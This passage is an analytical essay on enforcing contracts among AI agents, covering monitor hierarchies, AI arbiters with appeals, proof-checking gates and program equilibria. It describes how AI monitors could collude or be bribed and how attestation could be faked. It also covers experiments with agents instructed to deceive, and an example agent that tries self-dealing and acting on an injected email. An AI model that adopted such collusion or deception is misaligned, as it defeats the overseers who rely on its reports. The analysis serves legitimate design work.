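The paper also describes a case that doesn't require ethical agents. The laboratories fail because testing destroys the evidence. Even a thousand samples wouldn't help, because a laboratory has reason to test honestly only if another test may follow, and the samples eventually run out. A mathematical proof, however, can be checked any number of times. Strulovici shows that when evidence is reproducible, selfish investigators can establish a fact with any desired precision if the rewards and punishments are large enough. Each investigator gains if later reports confirm its own and loses if they contradict it. An investigator that reports against a strong existing belief gains a lot if later reports confirm its report and loses only a little if they don't.

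Some disputes between AI agents would resemble the proof. If a contract required one agent to deliver a program that passes certain tests, any number of arbiters could rerun the tests. Others would resemble the blood sample, such as a dispute over what a web page showed last Tuesday or what two agents agreed in an unrecorded conversation. Good records would help with these, but the record keeper would need a reason not to alter them.

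### Testing the monitor with planted violations

A monitor that does its job well may leave itself with nothing to find, and its employer then can't tell whether it is checking at all. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a working version of an article published in 2012) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Bob will always report a mismatch if Ann pays him extra for reporting one, and he won't bother to count if she pays him the same whatever he reports.

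She solves this by occasionally taking money from the till herself, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The economist David Rahman works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, when effort costs each of them 1. The employer secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If Friday is told to work nine times in ten (μ = 0.9), Robinson gets 1.11 for a correct report of work and 10 for a correct report of shirking. If he watches Friday, he expects 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 in pay. If he rests and always reports work, he expects 1 in pay and saves 1 in effort, so he is equally well off.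 Any proportional increase in both payments makes watching the better choice.

Planted violations lose work, since Friday does nothing useful when he shirks on orders. Rahman notes that Friday could give a harmless signal instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. Planting violations less often loses less work but requires a larger reward for reporting each one. With one planted violation in a thousand, Robinson must receive 1,000 for reporting it, so an employer who can't pay more than 100 has to plant at least one in a hundred.

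Real organisations use the same method. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality the client already knows. An operator could test an AI arbiter with invented disputes whose correct outcome it has fixed in advance, which would cost very little compared with a worker's lost day.

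The scheme stops the regress at the employer, who needs no further monitor to know what she planted. But it depends on secrecy, because if Friday tells Robinson what his orders are, both can collect their pay without effort. Rahman concedes that the contract is not robust to such collusion, but replies that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium because neither gains by being the only one to share. This gives little protection if the two can talk freely. Strulovici adds that the employer must be committed to the contract and must not collude with the workers herself. An operator that plants test cases for an AI arbiter knows the answers and could sell them to the arbiter's owner.

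### AgentCity and the panel at its top

Several recent designs for groups of AI agents stack monitors in layers, with a body of people as the final layer. *AgentCity* (2026), by Anbang Ruan and Xing Zhang of the NetX Foundation, describes the most detailed of these designs. The foundation is developing a blockchain for AI agents, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when its conditions are met.

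AgentCity divides power between agents, software and people. Agents from different owners propose tasks, debate them, and vote by ranking the proposals. Winning proposals become smart contracts unless an automatic check finds that they exceed their budget or break the basic rules. Agents then bid to do the work, and each agent that does it must file a tamper-evident record of what it did before anyone evaluates the result. A module called the Guardian uses two separate scorers to compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, and freezes the task if the behaviour looks wrong. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work so that the system can compare their results.

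People form the last layer. Every agent has a registered human owner, who bears the penalty if the agent misbehaves. An Override Panel of human adjudicators can freeze or unfreeze activity, order sanctions and amend the basic rules. At least five must take part in a decision, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. No adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type, and none may have ties to an agent in the case. Each puts up a deposit, which the others can confiscate by a two-thirds vote.

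The deposits are meant to make bribery too expensive. Under the recommended settings, the adjudicators' deposits together equal the value of the mission they oversee. Ruan and Zhang calculate that corrupting a majority would cost 67 to 80 per cent of that value, and call such bribery economically irrational. If a mission is worth 700 and each of seven adjudicators deposits 100, bribing five would cost 500. That would deter a party that stood to gain 400 from a crooked ruling, but one that could take the whole 700 would still profit by 200.

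Five corrupt adjudicators might also charge less than 100 each. An adjudicator loses the deposit only if colleagues vote to confiscate it, and two honest members of a panel of seven can't reach the required two-thirds. Ruan and Zhang also provide for a watchdog, but it has to be willing to act against the panel, which brings back the question the panel was supposed to settle.

AgentCity also has limited funds. At the default settings, its treasury takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so its managers would have to adjust the fees or payments to keep it solvent. A system this short of money can't raise rewards from one level to the next, as Strulovici's monitors would require.

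AgentCity therefore relies on honest adjudicators, and the paper lists as an assumption that enough of them decide competently and in good faith. If the panel is compromised and most of the working agents are hostile, the agents pass bad laws, the software carries them out, and nobody intervenes. AgentCity also relies on four "clerk" agents that register owners, run debates, prepare evidence and turn approved proposals into contracts, but the security analysis does not cover a corrupt clerk. A dishonest clerk could mislead an honest panel by choosing which evidence to show it.

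The paper gives no results for the full system. Ruan and Zhang have registered their hypotheses in advance and run small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiment will follow 200 agents for 200 rounds under four regimes, from no rules to the complete design. Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc with identical rankings. Identical rankings are the easiest kind of collusion to detect, and Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that agents who coordinate only on high-stakes votes might never be detected. A program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the human panel, so even a complete success would not show whether real adjudicators with money at stake would do their job.

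### Courts of token holders and courts of law

AgentCity develops part of a broader plan for economies of AI businesses, set out in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026). The plan has the same three branches but relies more on hardware. Agents work inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program ran there. A further layer checks the output and looks for anomalies before releasing a result. It can refer disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court run as a decentralised autonomous organisation, which operates by rules and votes recorded on a blockchain.

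In terms of the theorem, sealed hardware raises λ. If a processor certifies that an agent ran the agreed program on the agreed data, a false claim about either becomes much harder to sustain. But the certificate doesn't show whether the work was good or whether an unforeseen event excused a delay. Those disputes go up to the DAO, where λ again depends on people's judgment.

Ruan also plans more than sixty specialised institutions and places overseers in different institutions from those they oversee, to prevent capture. Separation makes casual favours less likely, but two institutions that can send each other money can still strike a deal. The evidence so far is a worked design for settling cross-border payments. It traces how a case would pass through the layers but doesn't test whether anyone could corrupt them. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when all participants would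 accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture relies on existing states for its last layer. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it. In their design, an independent registry ties each agent to an identified person or company. The agent carries machine-readable legal instruments, and software checks each act against them as it happens, taking account of the law then in force. Revoking the agent's authority works as a legal kill switch. Disputes that the software can't resolve can still go to ordinary courts.

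This arrangement uses existing courts as its top level, with their appeals, bailiffs, and judges who have salaries, careers and reputations. Many people expect courts to be reasonably honest, and by Strulovici's reasoning that expectation gives the lower levels their incentive. The registry is newer and weaker, because whoever controls it could detach an agent from its owner or revoke a rival's authority. Blycha and colleagues list its governance as an open question, along with a formal threat model and empirical validation. They also point out that courts are slow, so in practice the software would settle most matters and the court would act mainly as a threat.

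Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court, in an apparently novel decision, set aside an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no glaring errors, such as invented cases. Court review of arbitrators therefore helps only when the court can tell that something went wrong.

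### AI judges with appeals

Other designs use AI models as judges. In *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of civil litigation, AI agents play the lawyers and judges, and the losing side can appeal to a second judge. The second judgment is final because the simulation is designed to end there.

GenLayer, a blockchain built to settle disputes that ordinary code can't, has more layers. Its contracts can include terms such as "good faith", which AI models interpret. Each validator, a computer that checks transactions, runs one of these models. DefiLlama's *A conversation with David Riudor, founding member of GenLayer* gives the example of deciding who won an election. The system picks five validators, one proposes an answer, the others verify it, and the majority decides.

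According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, a party that disagrees can appeal within a set period by paying a bond. New validators join the original ones and first decide whether to reopen the case. If the case is reopened, a new leader proposes an answer and the whole group votes. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Successful appellants receive a reward, and unsuccessful ones may lose their bond.

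Strulovici's model leaves out how appeals change the incentives. A monitor in the model responds only to rewards and fines, so a wrongdoer can buy its silence by paying it the reward it would give up. Someone who unfairly loses a case also wants the disputed money back. If a corrupt ruling took 100 from that person, the winner would have to pay them nearly 100 to stop a promising appeal, and would keep almost nothing. The threat of an appeal can therefore deter bribery without an ever-growing reward, as long as the loser can afford the bond and expects a better hearing next time.

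Only a limited number of rounds are possible, however. Starting with five validators, eight doublings produce a panel of 1,280, and a network of a thousand validators would run out of new judges by then. The last layer is the full body of validators. GenLayer describes the final round as binding and its result as irreversible, with no human layer above it. If a majority of the validators are corrupt, the losing party has no further appeal within the system, though people who reject the outcome might abandon the ledger and continue on another copy.

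GenLayer's main defence against corruption is to choose validators at random, so a briber can't predict who will hear a case. Validators also submit encrypted votes before revealing them. But a briber could still publish a standing offer to pay any validator that votes a certain way, and check the revealed votes before paying. Random selection also gives no protection in the last round, when every validator votes.

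Some evidence suggests that AI models can arbitrate disputes competently. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared language models with UMA, a system whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes in Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Models with controlled access to public information closely matched UMA's final decisions and gave stable answers, though they couldn't predict from a market's rules which bets would be disputed. Matching UMA's decisions is limited evidence of competence if token holders vote for whatever pays them, because a model that learned to predict their votes would reproduce their bias.

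Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the payments company Circle, has outlined a system for deciding whether an AI agent's disputed work deserves payment. It would use AI jurors or arbitrators alongside human arbitrators, with deposits as security, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Allaire didn't present the system as available yet. How much it would differ from GenLayer depends on whether the humans or the models make the final decision.

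### Arbiters with the same model or the same operator

GenLayer justifies its panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges make mistakes independently, a larger panel is more reliable. Five independent judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 94 per cent of the time. But if the judges all run the same model and make the same mistakes, a panel of any size is right only 80 per cent of the time.

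An appeal to a larger panel can make a wrong ruling more likely. If a case is so misleading that each independent judge has only a 40 per cent chance of getting it right, a panel of five reaches the right answer 32 per cent of the time and a panel of eleven only 25 per cent. A wrong ruling from the larger panel also carries more authority. This is why GenLayer wants validators to run diverse models. But models from different companies may still share training data and blind spots, and validators that pay their own computing bills have a reason to pick the cheapest model.

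AgentCity has the same weakness when it compares several agents' work. Ruan and Zhang warn that if all the agents use one model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated and are less likely to be detected. A company that tampered with the model could affect the workers and their checkers at once. Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several providers, but have not directly tested this defence.

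In Strulovici's chain, λ is lower when monitors share a model, because whatever fooled one monitor will probably fool the next. This matters even in a short hierarchy with an honest judge at the top. Suppose a defector faces a fine of 1.5, two paid monitors stand between the defector and the judge, and everyone above the defector investigates every accusation. The first monitor needs a reward of 1.5 to refuse a bribe, so it must face a fine of at least 1.5/λ to deter it from making false accusations. The second monitor's reward must match that fine, so its own fine must be at least 1.5/λ². If investigations succeed 90 per cent of the time, that minimum is 1.85. At 50 per cent it is 6. If a shared blind spot lowers the rate to 10 per cent, it is 150, which is a hundred times the defector's fine and possibly more than an AI monitor's owner has deposited.

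A shared operator causes a different problem, because it makes collusion easier. To collude, two monitors with separate owners must find each other, agree on a bribe and trust each other to keep quiet. If one company runs both, it can instruct the second to approve whatever the first did. Using different models would not help, since the company controls them all. AgentCity bars adjudicators whose registered address is linked to an agent in the case, but the rule catches only links recorded in the registry, and the registrar is one of the clerks whose honesty the design assumes. If a single company runs every layer, another layer adds expense without adding anyone who could want a different outcome.

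## Contracts executed by code and agents that read each other's code

Unlike the monitors and judges in those layers, a program can't take a bribe, because it has no use for money and no choice about what it does next. If a program could do all of an enforcer's work, premise 2 of the regress argument would be false and the chain of enforcers could end with the program, as it does with Hurwicz's tyre spikes. But people write the program, run it and supply its information, and each of them might have a reason to cheat.

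### Deposits that code controls

A self-executing contract is a program, such as a smart contract on a blockchain, that holds the parties' assets and pays them out by fixed rules. Before playing the prisoner's dilemma, two agents could each put 1.5 in escrow with a program that neither controls. If exactly one agent defects, the program sends that agent's deposit to the other. Otherwise, it returns both deposits. The payoffs are the same as under the formal contract, so cooperation is again dominant. Because the program already holds the deposits, the defector also can't move the money out of reach.

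The program must still determine who defected. If the promised act is a payment on the same ledger, the program can read it there. If the act happens elsewhere, someone has to report it, and programmers call the source of such reports an oracle. Escrow removes discretion over the payment, but a false report still moves the 1.5 just as a corrupt collector would.

Escrow also ties up money, because an agent that could gain a million by cheating has to lock up more than a million for as long as the agreement lasts. And code can't control some assets. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025), a white paper from the foundation behind the Story blockchain, describes how agents could license data to each other. The seller proposes terms, and the buyer accepts by creating a token on the ledger that records them. The code can exchange the token for the data in one step and divide later royalties. But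 the buyer can then copy the data, and no program on the ledger can delete the copy. The proposal therefore includes a "legal wrapper" that lets the parties go to court over what happens off the ledger, so a court is still the last layer of enforcement for those terms.

### A proof for every action

Escrow penalises a breach after it happens, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts* aims to prevent breaches with a software gate called the Airlock. Two parties sign a contract written in a formal language. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that the agent doing the work must prove it has met to release payment, and rules for ending the contract otherwise. That agent runs inside the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool, such as one that books a hotel.

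In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and the agent's €300 fee. Because no formula can determine whether a hotel is good, the parties choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and accept the model's recorded ratings as final.

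Before a tool runs, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that using it will keep every clause. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let *s* be the current state, which includes what the agent has booked, spent and sent. A description of the tool gives every state *s*′ that could arise while it runs. If C stands for all the clauses together, the core of the statement is:

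For every *s*′ that the tool could produce from *s*, C(*s*′) holds.

The agent must prove this for every *s* consistent with what it can see, and allow for changes that may happen while the Airlock checks the proof. Suppose the agent has committed €900 and wants to book another hotel for up to €1,200. The total could reach €2,100, so the statement is false, no valid proof exists, and the booking doesn't run. If the second hotel costs at most €1,000, the proof is simple arithmetic. Other proofs may be hard to find, but the untrusted agent has to find them, and the Airlock only does the mechanical work of checking them.

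The paper illustrates this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The model then rates the hotel 5, and a repeated request returns the same rating. When the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to a stranger, the Airlock blocks the attempt. It also blocks a premature claim for the fee. Once the agent has made the bookings and obtained the visa, it can prove that it has met the goal and collect the €300 fee without the family's approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the fee. The Airlock never has to determine whether the agent is corrupt or has been tricked.

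The paper, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, proves that the clauses hold throughout, whatever the agent does. They also wrote the proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step. They have not yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs in time or at a reasonable cost, and the travel session is only an illustration. The theory so far covers one agent working under one contract.

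The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed, that the agent has no other way to act, and that the tool descriptions include everything the tools might do. Protecting the family also requires the Airlock's records to match the world and the clauses to express what the family wants. A payment company might charge a fee that its tool's description omits. A hotel might confirm a room and later refuse to provide it. If the contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, a useless trip would satisfy it. The model that rates hotels is also an arbiter, and a hotel could write its description to get a high score.

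### Programs that read each other

Escrow and the Airlock both give a program authority over the parties. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that the parties' own programs could enforce the agreement. In his model, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

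The simplest example is the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, and otherwise defect", known as CliqueBot. If both players submit it in the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate and get −1. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither can gain by switching programs, even though they meet only once. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player that changes its program can also change what its opponent does, which is impossible in the ordinary game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects.

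CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the text comparison with a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes looks like an infinite regress. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves it. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate, making P true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's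 theorem it proves P, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots with a limit on their search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, both defect.

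Duclaux and colleagues checked the theory of these limited programs in Lean and settled an open question about FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. When the two meet, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. An agent that trusts others until it has proof of bad faith therefore loses to one like FairBot, which cooperates only after proving that the other will too.

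The researchers also simulated populations of eight programs, in which those that earned more became more common. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Every population ended in full cooperation under one assumption about these outcomes, and about 96 per cent did under the opposite assumption.

### Language models as readers

Most AI agents are not short programs with provable behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general procedure can verify what an arbitrary program will do, and that one neural network can't easily interpret another's parameters. It proposes that agents write their strategies as readable code and use language models to interpret it. Earlier software was poor at interpreting code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), code analysis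 was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Much stronger models have since appeared.

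Even 84 per cent accuracy could be enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose two agents each judge the other's program correctly 84 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and cooperate only with a program they judge cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect a payoff of −1.16. An agent that always defects can expect −1.68, because the other will usually recognise it and defect too. However, nobody wrote the programs in the benchmark to fool a reader. A disguised defector would do better than a cooperator if it could pass as one more than 42 per cent of the time.

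Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before rewriting its own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote more misleading code but did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

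The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied more on the opponent's past behavior, so the later cooperation may be due more to repetition than to transparency. The experiment also guaranteed that the code the agents saw was real.

### The program shown and the program that runs

Outside an experiment, an agent could display CliqueBot but run a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that behaves however the player chooses but looks the same to the other player, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program instead of reading it leaves a similar gap, because the program may behave well on the test inputs and differently on others.

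The usual remedy is remote attestation, in which a trusted execution environment, like those in Ruan's plan, signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses attestation so that the parties can check which version of the Airlock is running, whoever owns the machine. They must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust the chip to withstand attacks by an owner who may have physical access to it. *Conditional Recall* cites attacks that exploit a processor's cache timing, speculative execution, and memory access patterns. An attacker who extracted the signing key this way could falsely certify that a program was running.

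Even perfect attestation can't keep a machine running. An owner that shut down the Airlock could delay both the agency's fee and the family's refund. Attestation also doesn't prevent authorised changes. Anyone authorised to update a contract's code can rewrite its terms, and the validators who run a ledger could agree to change its rules.

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* makes one such dependence explicit. The system wraps agents whose internals nobody can read, and each agent makes a binding declaration that it will cooperate or defect. The results cover stag hunts, games where cooperating is best if the others cooperate but risky if they might not. With the wrapper, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection. The proof requires a truthful oracle, and Ondras includes an example of an untruthful one. Users can therefore see exactly what they are trusting, but the system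 gives the oracle's operator no reason to be truthful.

### How far a small trusted part helps

Defenders of these systems can reply that people have to trust something, and that a small program is easier to guard than an official with discretion. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes the goal as "an open mechanism, small enough to be checked". Experts can examine the proof checker once, and people can then use it with any agent.

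The Airlock also logs the requests it accepts, with their proofs, and both parties can read the log. Anyone who doubts a decision can run the proof through another checker. This makes the evidence reproducible, the condition under which Strulovici found that even selfish investigators can establish the truth. Someone could still bribe a programmer to plant a flaw, but the programmer would have to hide it in code that anyone can inspect.

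This defence is strong for checking proofs but weaker for facts, hardware and the wording of clauses. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* itself cites research that found failures in the specifications of formally verified systems and in their interactions with unverified components. A briber would probably target the same weaknesses. The paper suggests that, before signing, the parties list each remaining assumption and who is responsible for it. For instance, a payment company might accept responsibility for charging no more than the agreed limit. If it broke that promise, the family would need a deposit, an insurer or a court to recover the money. The regress of enforcers would continue, but only over whether the company had overcharged.

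Code comes closest to removing the need for another enforcer when the terms, evidence and assets are all in one system, such as when two agents swap tokens on the same ledger. Even then, the parties depend on whoever runs the ledger.

The same tools could help enforcers collude. Duclaux and colleagues warn that cooperation between AI agents becomes collusion when the agents are supposed to check each other. In their experiments, agents that knew more about each other's programs generally cooperated more. Even monitors with separate owners could rely on each other to keep a corrupt bargain if each could read the other's code. A designer might therefore want to let the parties to an agreement read each other's code, but hide each monitor's code from the parties and from the other monitors.

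## Repeated games in which the enforcer is also a player

Where code can't settle the facts or hold the assets, a person, company or AI agent with its own interests has to punish breaches. In game theory, such an enforcer can have a reason to do its job even when nobody can punish it for failing to, as long as everyone expects to keep dealing with each other and the enforcer would lose something if those dealings ended.

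The simplest arrangement has no separate enforcer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents with a discount factor δ of at least ½ can keep each other cooperating by threatening to defect forever after a breach. Once both expect defection, neither loses anything by carrying out the threat.

Other punishments leave the punisher worse off. An agent may have to turn down a profitable trade with the offender, pay for an investigation or risk retaliation. Each member of a group would therefore rather leave the punishing to someone else. The group could punish members who fail to punish, which game theorists call second-order punishment. But second-order punishment has the same drawback, so it seems to need third-order punishment, and so on.

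### One rule for punishers of every order

A group can cover all these orders with one rule that requires agents to punish whoever last broke it. An agent that fails to punish has broken the rule, so it becomes the next target.

Suppose B has a duty to punish A's breaches, C to punish B's, and A to punish C's. In the round after a breach, the punisher loses 1 and the offender loses 3. Now A breaks the agreement. If B punishes A, B loses 1. If B does nothing, C punishes B in the next round, and B's loss of 3 is worth 3δ now, where δ is the discount factor. B therefore punishes A if 3δ is at least 1, so when δ is at least ⅓. If B failed anyway, C would face the same choice, and if C failed too, A would.

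The same penalty deters a first breach, since defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma also gains an agent 1. An agent that defected and neglected its duty in the same round would gain 2, so the rule has to punish each breach separately.

The three agents guard each other in a circle, as in Hurwicz's treasure example, but here each has a definite reason to act. As in that example, the outcome in which no agent does its duty is also stable.

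The rule also needs a game with no known last round. If everyone knows which round is last, no later penalty can follow it, so nobody gives up 1 to punish in that round. There is then no credible penalty for breaking the rule in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the rule fails from the start. A chance of another round can be enough to sustain it. If agents value next round's payoffs at 90 per cent of today's, and another round follows with probability ½, the effective δ is 0.45 and the rule holds. If the probability is ⅓, the effective δ is 0.3 and the rule fails.

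In *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, the law professors Paul Mahoney and Chris Sanchirico (2003) apply this reasoning to social norms. They argue that there is only an "illusory" problem in getting bystanders to punish a breach that didn't harm them, though many scholars had assumed bystanders would be reluctant. They trace the mistake to the use of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, as the standard example. Tit-for-tat treats defecting to punish a cheat the same as cheating. They recommend "def-for-dev", short for defect-for-deviate, in which agents defect against anyone who has deviated from the rule. Sparing a deviator is also a deviation, so bystanders punish to avoid being punished themselves.

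In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule of this kind can even make punishing profitable. Suppose an offender must cooperate in the next round while its partner defects. The offender gets −3 instead of −1, and the partner gets 0 instead of −1. The offender gains 1 from the breach and then loses 2, discounted to 2δ, so the rule deters a breach if δ is at least ½. The offender could gain 1 by refusing its punishment and defecting too, but it would then face the same penalty a round later. The agents need no more patience than under a threat to defect forever, and they are cooperating again after one round.

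### The folk theorem and penal codes

The general result behind these examples is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The theorem uses two terms that *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) defines formally. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing outcomes. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is −2, because an agent facing a defector can always defect too.

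By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can see each other's moves, practically any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax are the average payoffs of some equilibrium. James Friedman proved a version in 1971 for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players would actually carry out the threats behind the agreement.

Dilip Abreu showed in 1988 how simple those threats can be. A group of *n* players needs only *n* + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player, so three agents need four. Whenever a player departs from the current plan, the group starts that player's punishment plan from the beginning. The same punishment plan applies whether the player broke the original agreement, failed to punish someone else or resisted its own punishment, so further levels of punishment need no extra plans. Strategies of this form can sustain every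 outcome that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can.

Abreu also studied "stick-and-carrot" plans, in which players return to cooperation after a short, harsh punishment. This return rewards everyone who carried out the punishment, which gives them a reason to do it.

The folk theorem shows that agents can sometimes enforce an agreement without an outside enforcer, but it applies to bad agreements as well as good ones. Suppose one agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma while the other defects in nine rounds out of twenty. The first averages −1.9 per round and the second −0.55. Both do better than the −2 they would get if they always defected, so patient agents can sustain this exploitation by threatening to defect forever if either departs from it.

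The economist Kaushik Basu gives a human case in ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*. A person who doesn't believe in caste may obey its rules for fear of ostracism. The people who would ostracise that person may not believe in caste either, but fear ostracism themselves if they don't join in. Second-order punishment can therefore sustain a rule that nobody in the group wants.

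### An enforcer with a stake in cooperation

So far, all the players have had the same role. When they sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats, economists call it community enforcement. In specialised enforcement, one player has the job of punishing. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) compares the two in a model where the specialist is self-interested and so needs an incentive to punish.

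Every round, each producer chooses how much effort *x* to put into something that benefits the group, such as correcting a shared database. The effort costs the producer *x* and gives every other member a benefit of f(*x*). In a group of *k* + 1 producers with no enforcer, the strongest threat is that everyone will stop working forever after any breach. Working is then worth (*k*f(*x*) − *x*)/(1 − δ) to each producer. Shirking is worth *k*f(*x*) now and nothing later. The highest effort the group can sustain makes the two equal, which simplifies to:

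*x* = δ*k*f(*x*).

Suppose one member stops producing and becomes the enforcer. After seeing how much effort everyone made, it can spend *y* to punish a producer, who loses g(*y*). The enforcer punishes a shirker once, and all the producers work as normal in the next round. If the enforcer doesn't punish a shirker, all the producers stop working forever.

A producer that shirks saves *x* and loses g(*y*). An enforcer that fails to punish saves *y* and loses the benefit *k*f(*x*) in every later round. Those later rounds are worth δ + δ² + …, or δ/(1 − δ), times one round's benefit. The highest levels of effort and punishment therefore satisfy:

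*x* = g(*y*) and *y* = (δ/(1 − δ))*k*f(*x*).

The producers work because they fear the enforcer, and the enforcer punishes because it fears that they will stop working if it doesn't. Enforcement is again circular, contrary to premise 5 of the regress argument, and it doesn't depend on an honest guard.

Suppose that f(*x*) = √*x*, there are five members (*k* = 4), and the members are very impatient (δ = 0.1). Without an enforcer, *x* = 0.4√*x*, so each producer puts in 0.16. Each receives 4 × 0.4 from the others and pays 0.16, which leaves 1.44, or 7.2 for the group. With an enforcer, the result depends on how much harm it can do for each unit it spends:

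| Arrangement | Effort per producer (*x*) | Punishment the enforcer would carry out (*y*) | Total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five producers, no enforcer | 0.16 | none | 7.2 |
| Four producers, weak enforcer: g(*y*) = *y* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.3 |
| Four producers, strong enforcer: g(*y*) = 4*y* | 3.16 | 0.79 | 15.8 |

The weak enforcer gets slightly more work out of each producer, but not enough to replace the producer the group gave up. The strong enforcer more than doubles the total. With these numbers, the group breaks even when each unit the enforcer spends reduces the offender's payoff by about 1.16 units.

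The advantage of specialised enforcement grows as players become more patient. A producer has to give something up in every round to cooperate, whereas an enforcer gives something up once, to punish, and then benefits from cooperation in every later round. To preserve the arrangement, the enforcer would give up as much as a ninth of one round's benefit at δ = 0.1, and up to nine times one round's benefit at δ = 0.9. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that an enforcer is more worthwhile in larger groups and when it can watch more interactions at once. The second finding would favour software monitors, which can follow many agreements cheaply.

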